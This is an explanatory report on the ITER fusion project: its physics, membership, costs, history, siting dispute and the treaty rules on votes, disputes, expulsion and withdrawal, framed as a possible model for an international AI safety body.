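# ITER: how a fusion research consortium has kept geopolitical rivals as members, and what an AI safety body could take from it

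## What is ITER, and who runs it?

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Seven members own and pay for it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want to find out whether fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce much more energy on earth than is needed to sustain it. The name started as an acronym for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor and is also Latin for "the way". American and Soviet leaders took up the idea in 1985. The seven members signed the treaty that governs the project, the ITER Agreement, on 21 November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007.

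### The machine

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. ITER will fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, which is plentiful in seawater, and tritium, which is radioactive and so scarce that the world's supply is about 20 kilograms a year. When deuterium and tritium nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which fly apart at great speed, carrying the released energy. Getting the nuclei to meet is hard because both are positively charged and repel each other. They fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to around 150 million degrees Celsius. At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles.

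A plasma that touched a solid wall would cool down and damage the wall. Charged particles follow magnetic field lines, so Soviet physicists in the 1950s designed the tokamak, which uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from the wall. It is a doughnut-shaped steel chamber, called the vacuum vessel, surrounded by large magnet coils. The coils bend the field lines into rings, and an electric current through the plasma twists them. Without the twist, the particles would drift outwards and hit the wall.

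ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Physicists call the ratio of fusion power to heating power Q, so the target is a Q of 10. The highest Q any tokamak has reached is 0.67, at the Joint European Torus in England. A high Q is also desirable because the plasma would mostly keep itself hot. About a fifth of the energy from each reaction stays with the helium nucleus, which the magnets keep inside the plasma. At 500 megawatts, that provides 100 megawatts of internal heating, twice what the external heaters supply. Physicists call this state a burning plasma, and no tokamak has yet reached it.

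Q counts only the heat that goes into the plasma as input, so a Q of 10 overstates the energy gain of the whole plant. World Nuclear News notes that the plant may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. ITER has no turbine, so it will not generate electricity and its heat will go to waste. The members hope to build prototype power reactors afterwards that will generate electricity.

This partly explains why governments wanted to share ITER. A bigger tokamak plasma holds its heat better, so the designers could not test a burning plasma cheaply on a small machine and scale up later. ITER's plasma will have about six times the volume of the plasma in JT-60SA, the Japanese machine that held the previous record. A country that built ITER alone would pay the full cost of a reactor that earns nothing and might miss its target. Even if it succeeded, the result would mainly be a reason to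 fund the next reactor. Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran energy research for the US government in the 1980s, and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov both thought that none of the leading fusion countries could afford such a reactor alone.

They were right about the expense. The first estimates were around €5 billion. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, reports that the European Court of Auditors now puts Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Press reports still give €22 billion for the entire project, but that figure must have been calculated differently, since Europe pays less than half. Each member pays its own manufacturers out of its own budget, so any total is rough.

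### The members and their shares

Europe covers 45.6 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members covers 9.1 percent, according to ITER. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.) The members deliver about nine-tenths of what they owe in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. In return, each member gets access to all the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates. On paper that is a very good bargain for a member with a 9.1 percent share, though how much know-how members actually share depends on the project's rules.

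The European Union takes part through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is the legal member. Euratom is also the host party, which provides the site and contributes the largest share, while France is the host state. Euratom's participation covers the 27 EU countries and, since 1 January 2026, Switzerland, which lost its place after 2020 because of a dispute with the EU and returned by joining Europe's procurement agency for ITER. The United Kingdom stopped taking part after it left the EU and Euratom, and ITER now honours existing contracts with British companies but signs no new ones. Neither country was ever a member in its own right, so ITER's seven members stayed the same.

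Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada have technical cooperation agreements with the project. These do not make them members.

### Who decides and who builds

The ITER Council governs the project. Representatives of every member meet about twice a year, usually in June and November, to review manufacturing, assembly, licensing and finances. The Council also decides on the schedule and appoints the Director-General, under voting rules set out in the ITER Agreement. Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, has been Director-General since 2022.

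The Director-General heads the ITER Organization, the international body that is building the reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance and will run it. The organization must make the parts work together as one machine and satisfy the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR, because French safety law still applies to the reactor despite the international treaty. ASNR's decisions can greatly affect the schedule. In June 2026 the Council welcomed ASNR's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from the French version of the European rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expects to save time and money. The vessel stays under full nuclear safety oversight, as NEI Magazine points out.

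Each ITER member has a domestic agency, and these agencies buy most of the reactor's parts. They have their own staff and budgets and sign their own contracts with industry. The ITER Organization, which is in charge of assembling the reactor, therefore depends on suppliers it did not hire and does not pay.

The vacuum vessel, for example, is a ring of nine steel sectors, each weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally responsible for seven and South Korea for two. A 2016 agreement moved two of Europe's sectors to Korea, which delivered its fourth and last in November 2024. Europe's domestic agency, Fusion for Energy, assigned its five to a group made up of Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto. The last of these reached the site in the autumn of 2026, about 16 years after manufacturing began. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) describes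 it as the last large ITER component to arrive.

On site, workers wrap each sector in thermal shielding and attach two magnet coils of about 310 tonnes each to form a sector module. Each module contains parts from three members. For instance, Korea or Europe makes the steel sector, and Japan or Europe makes the coils. The main contractor for assembling the tokamak is CNPE, a Chinese-led consortium, according to ITER's *Sector module #7 finalized*.

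### Where construction stands

Seven of the nine sector modules are now in the pit where the reactor will stand. Crews lowered the seventh on 25 and 26 November 2026, bringing the ring to 280 of its 360 degrees. It was the first module that had to go down between two already in place. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), which draws on ITER's own article, "A tight squeeze", the crew held the load 14 centimetres outwards from its final position to widen the gaps, and still had less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points. The descent took four hours, with regular stops to let the swaying die down.

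The last two modules should follow in the first half of 2027. The previous plan scheduled the final one for December 2027, and ITER (2026) attributes the gain to practice and a better assembly sequence. Crews must then align and weld the nine modules into a single sealed chamber. That is a different kind of job from lifting them, so faster lifting does not guarantee faster welding and alignment.

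Under Baseline 2024, the current project plan, ITER should begin research operation in 2034, deuterium fusion without tritium in 2035, and full operation in 2039.

Those dates are much later than the old ones. The project once aimed for a "first plasma", a short test at low power, in 2018, and in 2016 the Council moved that to 2025. Then engineers found serious faults in two of the main components. Chlorine residues and stress had cracked the cooling pipes on the thermal shields, and about 23 kilometres of piping had to be removed. The vessel sectors had also warped during welding, leaving mismatches of up to two centimetres along edges that have to meet within millimetres. One module, which a crew had lowered into the pit in May 2022, had to be taken out for repair. According to NEI Magazine, keeping the 2025 date would have meant running a machine with known defects. The new plan drops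 the early test, replaces the chamber's beryllium lining with tungsten and, as ITER (2025) explains, cuts assembly from four stages to two. The machine that starts up in 2034 will be far more complete than the one planned for 2025, so the real delay is somewhat less than the nine years between those dates.

The Council moved slowly on the plan. It accepted it as a working schedule in June 2024 but was still discussing it as a proposal that November (ITER, 2024). At its 38th meeting, on 25 and 26 June 2026, it praised the project's performance under Baseline 2024, and the members "resolved to continue working together". No statement from a November 2026 session had appeared by early December.

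The project's schedule and spending figures are more useful for judging its progress than the Council's praise. The Council used the phrase "strong project execution" in the headlines of its November 2024, November 2025 and June 2026 statements. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of schedule and under its planned spending for 2024 and 2025, and by the summer of 2026 module assembly was almost six months ahead. But the project drew up this timetable after the faults came to light, so being ahead of it is better evidence of how well the repairs and lifting have gone than of whether the original promise was realistic.

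### Rivals on one site

Many of ITER's members are on bad terms with one another. The European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea have imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China controls exports of rare earths. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020. All of these members still have seats on the ITER Council.

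Russia is the starkest case. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) treats Moscow's role in the reactor as an exception to a general break, and Russia does not seem to be leaving. Sputnik's *俄庫爾恰托夫研究所所長：俄方代表將在ITER管理機構中擔任多職位* (2026) reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's best-known nuclear research centre, told a congress of young scientists in early December 2026 that Russians would take up several posts in ITER's management. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing that the country is still welcome abroad, so the claim is best treated with caution until the names are announced. According to the same report, Russia's share of the work is 25 systems, and more than 50 Russian institutes and companies are involved.

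None of ITER's seven members has left since the ITER Agreement came into force. They include governments that refuse one another advanced chips or the use of their airspace, yet still pay for a single steel vessel whose pieces have to match to within millimetres. The members may stay only because they have already spent so much, or because fusion power is still too far off to be worth a fight. If so, there is little for others to copy. But if the treaty and the way of sharing the work have helped keep them in, that would interest people who want the United States and China in one AI safety body, meaning an international institution for joint research on making advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse.

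## How did Cold War rivals come to build a reactor together?

American and Soviet leaders launched ITER in 1985, but their scientists had been exchanging fusion results since the 1950s. The members did not sign the treaty until 2006. In the meantime, the United States left and came back, Canada joined and left, and a dispute over where to build the reactor nearly split the project in two.

### The end of secrecy

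In the early 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each worked on fusion in secret. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the Soviet atomic bomb programme, visited Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, and lectured openly on his country's fusion experiments. A few days later a British MP asked the government whether it could now publish "equivalent information", according to Hansard (1956), the parliamentary record. Britain and the United States declassified the rest of their programmes in 1958, at a conference in Geneva.

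None of the three gave up much, because their physicists had separately run into the same difficulties and a working reactor was clearly a long way off. In *The ways and means of ITER*, the historian Åberg (2021) argues that fusion suited diplomacy so well because it was important and prestigious, but nobody expected usable results soon, so governments could share it without short-term risk. In return, each side got to see what the others had tried.

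To build a machine together, countries needed to agree on a design, but in the 1960s their research groups favoured different kinds of reactor. Then the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow reported that the plasma in T-3, an early tokamak, had reached 10 million degrees and held its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, about ten times better than any other fusion machine. Many Western physicists doubted the results. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* recounts that Lev Artsimovich, the head of fusion research at the institute, suggested that the British come and check.

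Five men from Britain's Culham laboratory went to Moscow with a laser. They fired it through the plasma in the Soviet T3 tokamak and measured the light that the electrons scattered. Fast electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths than slow ones, so the team could work out the temperature from the spread without relying on Soviet instruments. On 22 July 1969 they got a clear signal. Their paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), gave electron temperatures of up to 1 kiloelectronvolt, a little over 11 million degrees.

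The Soviet physicists now had confirmation that no one in the West could dismiss, and Western laboratories soon switched to the Soviets' working design. During the 1970s the United States, Europe and Japan all began building large tokamaks, helped by heavy government spending on new energy sources after the 1973 oil crisis. For the first time, the main fusion programmes were working towards roughly the same next machine.

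### INTOR, the reactor nobody built

In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed that countries build the next fusion machine together under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The idea came from Evgeny Velikhov, who had run the Soviet fusion programme since 1973. The IAEA set up a workshop called INTOR (International Tokamak Reactor), with teams from the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community. Its steering committee first met in Vienna in November 1978.

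The Soviet motive was practical. According to Åberg, the cost estimates were daunting and Soviet industry could not make all the parts the next generation of machines would need. The other three also worried about money. In ITER's *INTOR*, Masayoshi Sugihara, then a young Japanese physicist, remembers the project as "a kind of safety net" in case no country could afford the next step alone. Japan also got to chair the project, with Sigeru Mori in the role. A history published by Japan's fusion institute, NIFS, treats that as epoch-making, since Japanese scientists rarely led big international projects at the time.

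The workshop committee split the reactor into topics, such as magnets, fuelling, shielding and remote maintenance, and each team studied them at home as what members called homework. At the next session the teams compared answers, settled the differences they could and sent the rest back for more work. Weston Stacey, the engineer who led the American team, described the process in his memoir *Quest for a Fusion Reactor* (2010). The physicist Cohen, who reviewed the book, notes that more than 500 engineers and physicists contributed to the 650-page first report. According to the report, a reactor could start up around 1990 if governments expanded the supporting research at once. Another review, *Pre-ITER History Chronicled by Stacey* (Dean, 2011), gives cost estimates of $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion.

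No government took up the offer. INTOR's mandate did not commit anyone to construction, and the heads of the national programmes were unsure whether they wanted a joint reactor or one of their own. Stacey found the American leadership especially ambivalent. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 worsened relations further, and the Reagan administration then decided that demonstrating fusion as an energy source was a job for industry. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (McCray, 2014), a historian's summary of his 2010 article on ITER, describes European managers' suspicion that the Americans wanted to study plasma physics while Europe wanted a power source it could eventually sell.

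INTOR kept refining its design until ITER absorbed the project in the late 1980s. Cohen counts the trust that developed between the teams among INTOR's most important achievements, and many of its engineers moved straight into the ITER design team.

### The Geneva summit

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to gradually relieve his country of the costs of the arms race. Velikhov knew him personally and could phone him. *Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015) includes Velikhov's account of what followed. Western governments had been discussing a fusion programme without Moscow since their 1982 Versailles summit, but the talks had stalled. Velikhov therefore suggested fusion to Gorbachev as a topic for his first visit to Paris that autumn, and President Mitterrand liked the idea immediately. Michael Roberts, who ran international fusion programmes at the US Department of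 Energy, had heard the idea from Velikhov shortly before and was sure nothing would come of it.

On 25 October the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed to his American counterpart, George Shultz, that their countries jointly sponsor a multinational prototype reactor. The date comes from a CIA file, *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey, 1985).

Washington was divided over the joint project. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle opposed it. Some officials feared that the Soviet Union would learn secrets of "Star Wars", Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. Others objected to helping a government that was holding Andrei Sakharov, a co-inventor of the tokamak, in internal exile. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* reports that Charles Newstead, a fusion physicist at the State Department,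 remembered "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room, one of which he ended by pointing out that, unlike his opponents, he had a PhD in physics.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. The last of the 13 points in their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. William Martin, a senior official on Reagan's National Security Council, later called the fusion point the only tangible result of the summit. The two leaders agreed on little else and needed something to announce, which helps explain why the point survived the opposition to it.

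McCray lists several reasons why fusion suited the Cold War rivals well. Scientists on both sides already knew each other and had channels for exchanging results. Fusion promised clean energy that would benefit everybody, and it showed nuclear technology in a better light when the superpowers' arsenals were widely hated. Sharing the technology also still seemed fairly safe, as it had in the 1950s. Fusion had a further appeal for Gorbachev because, as Velikhov pointed out, it was one of the fields where Soviet scientists could work with any country as equals. Reagan reportedly liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working side by side.

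Even so, export controls were part of the project from the start. On the day of the statement, the White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a fact sheet for reporters, said that scientists in many nations already understood the basics of fusion devices, and that the United States and its allies would strictly follow the rules of COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc.

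### Politicians or physicists?

Historians and participants give different weight to the summit. McCray calls ITER a case of "technopolitics", the use of technology to pursue political goals, and stresses that the decisive push came from heads of state, not laboratory directors. Participants emphasize the cooperation that came before. Roberts told Degitz (2015), in *Michael Roberts*, that fusion cooperation did not start at Geneva but had built up over decades of visits and annual meetings. Dean concludes from Stacey's memoir that the 1985 proposal would not have been credible without INTOR. Åberg thinks it is a mistake to separate the science from the diplomacy. She argues that each big decision had to make sense to both scientists and diplomats, and that the real work was done "backstage" by the engineers, advisers and officials who reached compromises after the leaders had gone home.

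The evidence on timing favours McCray. INTOR had a concept, a cost estimate and hundreds of willing engineers by the end of 1979, but no government acted for the next six years. Politics alone does not explain why anything came of the statement, though. ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* notes that few of the other points were carried out. The fusion point had the support of four national programmes, which wanted a bigger machine and had already spent years designing one. Roberts, Velikhov and Stacey had an interest in crediting that earlier work, but McCray also cites the existing research community as a reason the leaders chose fusion.

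### Designing by committee

Velikhov wanted an agreement to develop a reactor but got one only to sketch a design for one. The Americans did not want the IAEA involved, and the Soviets did not want the European Community to count as a single party, but both gave way. Reagan and Gorbachev confirmed the plan at Reykjavik in October 1986, and delegates from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom chose the name ITER in Vienna the following March.

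Europe and Japan had less reason to be enthusiastic. Both were planning their own next reactors, which would compete with ITER for money, and many European scientists suspected that ITER was a gesture by the superpowers that would never be built. They joined because sharing a reactor would cost each of them less than building one alone. The Japanese government wanted such a reactor anyway, and came to treat ITER as the next stage of its national programme.

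The first design phase, the Conceptual Design Activities, lasted from 1988 to the end of 1990. About 50 physicists and engineers worked on it at Garching, near Munich. Because Europe hosted the work, the other three parties got the main chairmanships. An American chaired the Council, a Soviet physicist chaired the scientific advisory committee, and the management committee had a Japanese chair. The Council made all its decisions unanimously.

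The second phase, the Engineering Design Activities, began in 1992 and needed a much larger central team. Germany, Japan and the United States all offered to host it, and none would withdraw its offer. A task force reported that a single site would be best, and its list of the drawbacks of several sites was twice as long as its list of the advantages. The negotiators still chose three sites, in Garching in Germany, Naka in Japan and San Diego. They named Moscow the formal seat of the Council and put a foreigner in charge of each site, with a Russian in San Diego, a Frenchman in Naka and an American in Garching. The arrangement made the design work awkward, but it let every party show its own taxpayers something for their money. The same concern shaped the decision to divide the work among the parties instead of pooling cash, and that decision still governs how ITER's members contribute.

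Fairness also led to a larger reactor, as the design team tried to satisfy everyone. The technical advisers had warned against a radius of more than 7.75 metres, measured from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma, but by 1996 the design had reached 8.1 metres. The reactor now under construction has a radius of 6.2 metres. The first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, clashed with the Council and stepped down in 1994. He later said the search for compromise had often overridden the project's needs.

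Russia, which had replaced the Soviet Union, could not supply all the work and staff it owed. The parties had written a guideline on inadequate performance, but they worked around the gaps. Åberg attributes this to trust between people who had collaborated for years. Russia's partners also had little to gain from pushing it out, since the remaining three would have had to cover the full cost.

### Leaving and joining

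The United States left the project in 1998. A new majority in Congress was cutting public spending, including funding for fusion research. Technical and management complaints played a part, but Åberg considers national finances and politics decisive. She adds that the Americans had the least to lose. The CIA estimated that in the early 1980s only about 30 percent of the US fusion programme went into tokamaks, compared with roughly 80 percent in Japan, Western Europe and the Soviet Union. Many American researchers preferred smaller experiments on existing machines. The original political motive had also disappeared with the end of the Cold War, and oil was cheap again.

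The United States could leave without penalty, as could any party that felt it was getting too little. Fear of such departures motivated much of the effort to share everything equally. Equal treatment did not help in the American case, because the project offered a large tokamak and the United States did not much want one.

ITER came close to collapse. Japan, the most likely host, was in a financial crisis and asked to postpone construction by three years, while Russia could not contribute money. The three remaining parties kept the project going by halving the cost of the design. They gave up the goal of ignition, a plasma that keeps burning with no outside heating, and finished the smaller design in 2001.

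That November, Euratom, Japan, Russia and Canada, a newcomer, began negotiating over construction. The membership changed five times before the negotiations finished, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). China and the United States joined in February 2003, and South Korea followed in June. Canada, which had hoped to host the reactor, withdrew in December 2003, when only a French and a Japanese site were still in contention. India joined two years later.

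The United States rejoined after the machine's price had halved, and in time to have a say on the site. China, South Korea and India got a share in a design that others had spent more than a decade paying for. Roberts, in *The ITER Agreement*, also attributes their entry to earlier contacts. American fusion exchanges with China and South Korea had grown during the 1990s, and Roberts had worked with the head of the Indian programme on an IAEA council. The existing parties gained more contributors. Before India joined, the plan was for Europe to pay half and the other five a tenth each. India's entry brought the shares down to roughly their present level.

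### Cadarache or Rokkasho

In 2003 four sites were competing to host the reactor: Cadarache in France, Vandellòs in Spain, Rokkasho in northern Japan and one in Canada. The host would pay far more than anyone else but get the jobs, the contracts and the prestige. That spring, the United States invaded Iraq over the objections of France, Russia and China. In May, Davis (2003) reported in *Iraq divisions may affect reactor siting* that France's chances looked bleak and that Spain, which supported the war, was on much better terms with Washington. The US Department of Energy had not officially endorsed a site.

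The EU first had to settle its own contest, and in November 2003 its research ministers chose Cadarache. As compensation, Spain received the headquarters of Europe's domestic agency, which is in Barcelona rather than next to the reactor. Bernard Bigot, a later Director-General of ITER, told Åberg that this may have been the wrong choice technically but was necessary to move on.

Ministers from the six parties met at Reston, near Washington, in December 2003 and split evenly over where to build the reactor. The EU, China and Russia supported Cadarache, while Japan, the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho. The ministers announced that they had "two excellent sites" and asked for more studies. They also asked the ITER team to look into a "broader approach" to fusion, with extra research facilities alongside the reactor, which gave them something to offer the side that lost.

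The quarrel became public within weeks. On 9 January 2004 the US Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, said that Rokkasho was better because ships could deliver the large components directly; Cadarache is about 100 kilometres from its port. Cadarache's supporters replied that it already had a fusion laboratory and that Rokkasho's remoteness would put off staff. Ronald Parker, a former deputy director of ITER, told New Scientist (2004) that both sites were technically feasible and that the decision was purely political, with no scientists consulted. Critics in the same article alleged that Washington wanted to punish France over Iraq, or to win Japanese help with an expensive particle accelerator. Le Monde (2004) wrote that losing ITER would be a worse blow to France than any of its other foreign-policy setbacks of 2003.

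*The Economist*, in a passage reproduced in CounterVortex's *French nuclear threat*, said that people generally recognised the dispute over ITER's site as a proxy for the debate over the Iraq war. The camps fit that reading, since Japan and South Korea had sided with Washington. But the evidence about American motives comes from critics and journalists, not from documents or officials, and Spain, Britain and Italy supported both the invasion and, in the end, Cadarache. The war probably had more effect on which side the other members took than on whether there was a dispute, since Europe and Japan would have fought over the site anyway.

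Both camps tried to win over one more party and force a 4–2 vote. But a majority would have been of little use, because the losers could have left and taken their money with them. In November 2004 the EU proposed going ahead at Cadarache with only China and Russia. ITER describes this as part threat and part real prospect, and says it had a sobering effect. Over the following months the EU and Japan worked out what the host and the non-host would each get, and on 28 June 2005, in Moscow, all six parties agreed on Cadarache.

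In return, Europe promised Japanese suppliers part of its own share of the work, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost. Japan would pay 10 percent of that cost but could fill about a fifth of the industrial contracts and a fifth of the scientific posts, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). The EU also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and a future Japanese bid to host DEMO, the power reactor planned as ITER's successor.

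The Broader Approach was by now a formal programme of fusion projects in Japan, to which Europe and Japan would each contribute 46 billion yen (€339 million). The options included a computer simulation centre, a centre for running ITER experiments remotely, a facility for testing materials and a smaller "satellite" tokamak, which became JT-60SA.

Japan may well have gained more financially from giving up the site than Europe did from hosting it. Yasuo Shimomura, the Japanese physicist who led the international ITER team, said Japan conceded because it really wanted ITER and further delay would have damaged the whole fusion programme. The two explanations are compatible. Japan needed the reactor built more than it needed to host it, and the compensation let its government concede without humiliation.

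The negotiators finished the treaty text on 1 April 2006, and the seven parties signed it in Paris that November. Roberts, who had negotiated for the United States, wrote shortly afterwards that the design years had settled the "What" of ITER and the talks since 2001 had settled the "How", which covered money, votes, legal matters and intellectual property. He doubted that anyone would want to repeat those negotiations, and expected later international science projects to reuse the text with only minor changes. He was judging a text he had helped write, and no member had yet tested it.

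## What does the ITER Agreement bind members to, and can a member be expelled?

The ITER Agreement gives members no way to expel one another. Members can leave, but the process is slow and expensive, and the host party cannot leave at all. Each member can also veto the largest decisions, including whether the project continues after the treaty expires in October 2042, only three years after the reactor should reach full operation.

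The ITER Agreement, in full the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), came into force on 24 October 2007. Its 29 articles take up about ten pages in the Official Journal of the European Union, followed by annexes on intellectual property and on what the host must provide. Each member must contribute its agreed share of the cost and use whatever it gets from the project for peaceful purposes only. It must also not try to influence the staff, who may not take instructions from any government.

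The amounts and voting weights are in separate papers, which the negotiators settled in April 2006. The European Commission attached these papers to its proposal for concluding the treaty. Some were drafts for the Council to finish, so later versions may differ.

### Vetoes and votes

A member may send up to four representatives to the ITER Council, but they must present a single position. Article 6 lists the matters on which all seven members must agree, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget, any change in how members split the costs, the admission of new members and any proposal to amend the treaty. Staff rules, the main management structure, loans and cooperation agreements with outsiders also need unanimity. When the Council decides on these matters in writing between meetings, the 2006 draft of its rules requires explicit consent from every member, so a government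 can block a decision by not responding.

On everything else, the members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with weights that reflect what each pays. During construction, Europe has three votes and the other six members have one each, and a proposal needs six of the nine. Europe can therefore pass a proposal with any three others, while the other six can pass one without Europe only if they all agree. Once the reactor is operating, Europe will have six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A proposal will then need 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States will have 12 votes between them but will still need a fourth member.

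No single member can block a weighted vote in either period. A hostile member could stop the appointment of a new Director-General, for example, but the other six could still adopt the annual budget, update the schedule and appoint senior staff. If the Council failed to adopt a budget by January, the draft financial rules would let the ITER Organization keep spending within monthly limits based on the previous year's budget.

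Two further rules protect particular members. Decisions about safety and licensing need Europe's agreement, because French law applies on the site. The Council needs the consent of the members concerned before it reassigns a component, so a majority cannot take manufacturing work away from a member it is in dispute with.

Unanimity matters most when costs rise. The Council must agree unanimously on the total budget and the range within which a majority can later adjust it. Baseline 2024 raises the cost considerably. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), a resolution of 29 April 2026 on the accounts of several EU bodies, notes that the ITER Council had yet to formally adopt the new baselines, nearly two years after the ITER Organization submitted them. Parliament did not explain the delay, but the need for all seven members to approve a higher total probably contributed.

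### Disputes without a judge

Under Article 25, members that disagree must first talk to each other. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of the Council to mediate. If the chair comes from a member involved in the dispute, a representative of an uninvolved member takes over. The mediator has 30 days to call a meeting and another 60 to conclude it, and then writes a report recommending a solution, which the parties don't have to accept. They can go on to arbitration or some other procedure only if they agree to it and to its rules, so a member that expects to lose can decline.

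A member that stopped delivering its parts would therefore face diplomatic pressure but no court with automatic authority over the case, and it would keep its vote. Under the United Nations Charter, a state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, and the UN can suspend or expel members. The ITER Agreement has no equivalent to these rules.

The obligation to pay still matters in members' domestic politics, especially when officials have to defend a budget. The European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025), written to support the EU's nuclear research budget for 2028 to 2032, argues that Europe needs to fund ITER partly because the treaty obliges it to.

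### If six members wanted the seventh out

If six members wanted to expel the seventh, they could not add an expulsion clause to the treaty without its consent. Any member may propose an amendment under Article 28, but the Council must recommend it unanimously and all seven members must then ratify it, so the seventh could block it at either stage.

The six could not all withdraw and start again without the seventh, because Article 26 does not let the host party, Europe, leave. If the other five left, Europe would remain in the ITER Organization with the unwanted member. The reactor would also stay with the organization, which under the draft financial rules normally becomes the owner of each part when it accepts delivery. A companion treaty, which covers every member except the United States, protects the organization's property from confiscation and expropriation. The members could end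 the ITER Agreement early and sign a new one, but that would again need the consent of all seven.

General treaty law may also allow something close to expulsion. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if a state commits a "material breach", the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty between themselves and that state. A material breach means wrongfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The United States and India are not parties to the Convention, and it was written for treaties between states, whereas Euratom is an international organisation. But lawyers widely regard the core of Article 60 as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

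Article 60 would be of little use against a member that meets its obligations under the ITER Agreement, because the breach has to be of the Agreement itself. Invading a neighbour violates the UN Charter but not the ITER Agreement. The European Parliament has repeatedly objected to Russia's participation, but its 2026 resolution acknowledged that Russia had made all its contributions in kind. Even after a serious default, such as a refusal to hand over a magnet, all six other members would have to agree to act, including China and India in a case against Russia. The accused member would presumably deny that the breach was material, and again no court would be required to settle the question.

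In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called Russia's membership deeply problematic but conceded that excluding any party would in practice endanger the whole project. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied to such concerns that a state can leave only by its own choice.

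The six could still make membership less comfortable for the seventh. Each could withhold goods covered by its own export controls, and together they could outvote it on anything that does not require unanimity, including the election of the Council's chair. In 2026 the European Parliament noted with satisfaction that Russia had not taken the chair in the previous two years, when it was Russia's turn, but did not explain how that happened.

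### If a member wanted to leave

The withdrawal clause looks like an attempt to make departures like the American one of 1998 harder. Article 26 barred every member from leaving for the first ten years, until October 2017. Since then, any member except Europe has been able to withdraw by giving notice to the Director General of the IAEA, who keeps the original treaty. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice.

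A member that gave notice in March 2027 would leave on 31 December 2028, about 21 months later, because the draft financial rules make the financial year the same as the calendar year. Notice on any other day in 2027 would lead to the same date. Until then, the member would keep its seat and its vetoes and would have to continue contributing.

A member that left would still owe its full share of the construction cost, but it would no longer have to help pay for running the reactor. For each member other than Europe, the negotiators put the construction share at about 325,000 ITER units of account, the fixed units in which the project credits contributions. One unit equals 1,000 US dollars at January 1989 prices, so the share came to about $325 million in 1989 money.

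| Phase | Share of China, India, South Korea or Russia (each) | Share of Japan or the United States (each) | Would a member that left in 2028 still owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $325 million | $325 million | Yes |
| Operation, per year | $18.8 million | $24.4 million | No |
| De-activation | €28.1 million | €36.5 million | No |
| Decommissioning | €53 million | €68.9 million | No |

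(Dollar amounts are in January 1989 prices and euro amounts in January 2001 prices.)

The negotiators planned for 20 years of operation, over which Russia, for example, would pay $376 million in 1989 money, more than its share of building the reactor. On these figures, a member that left before operation began would avoid more than half of its lifetime bill. But construction has turned out to cost several times what the members expected, so the part of the bill that a member must pay even if it leaves has grown. Operation may also be shorter than planned. If it lasted only from 2034 to 2047, Russia would save about $244 million in 1989 money by leaving in 2028.

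A member that left later would owe more. Once the reactor is operating, the members will pay each year into a fund for dismantling it, because fusion with tritium makes the structure radioactive. A member that withdrew in 2040, for example, would owe its share of the dismantling costs built up by then.

A departing member would keep its existing licences to use the project's inventions, but it would lose its seat on the Council and its place in the experiments. It would also have paid for a machine and left before it produced any results. These losses matter to a government that cares about fusion research, but one that has lost interest could accept them.

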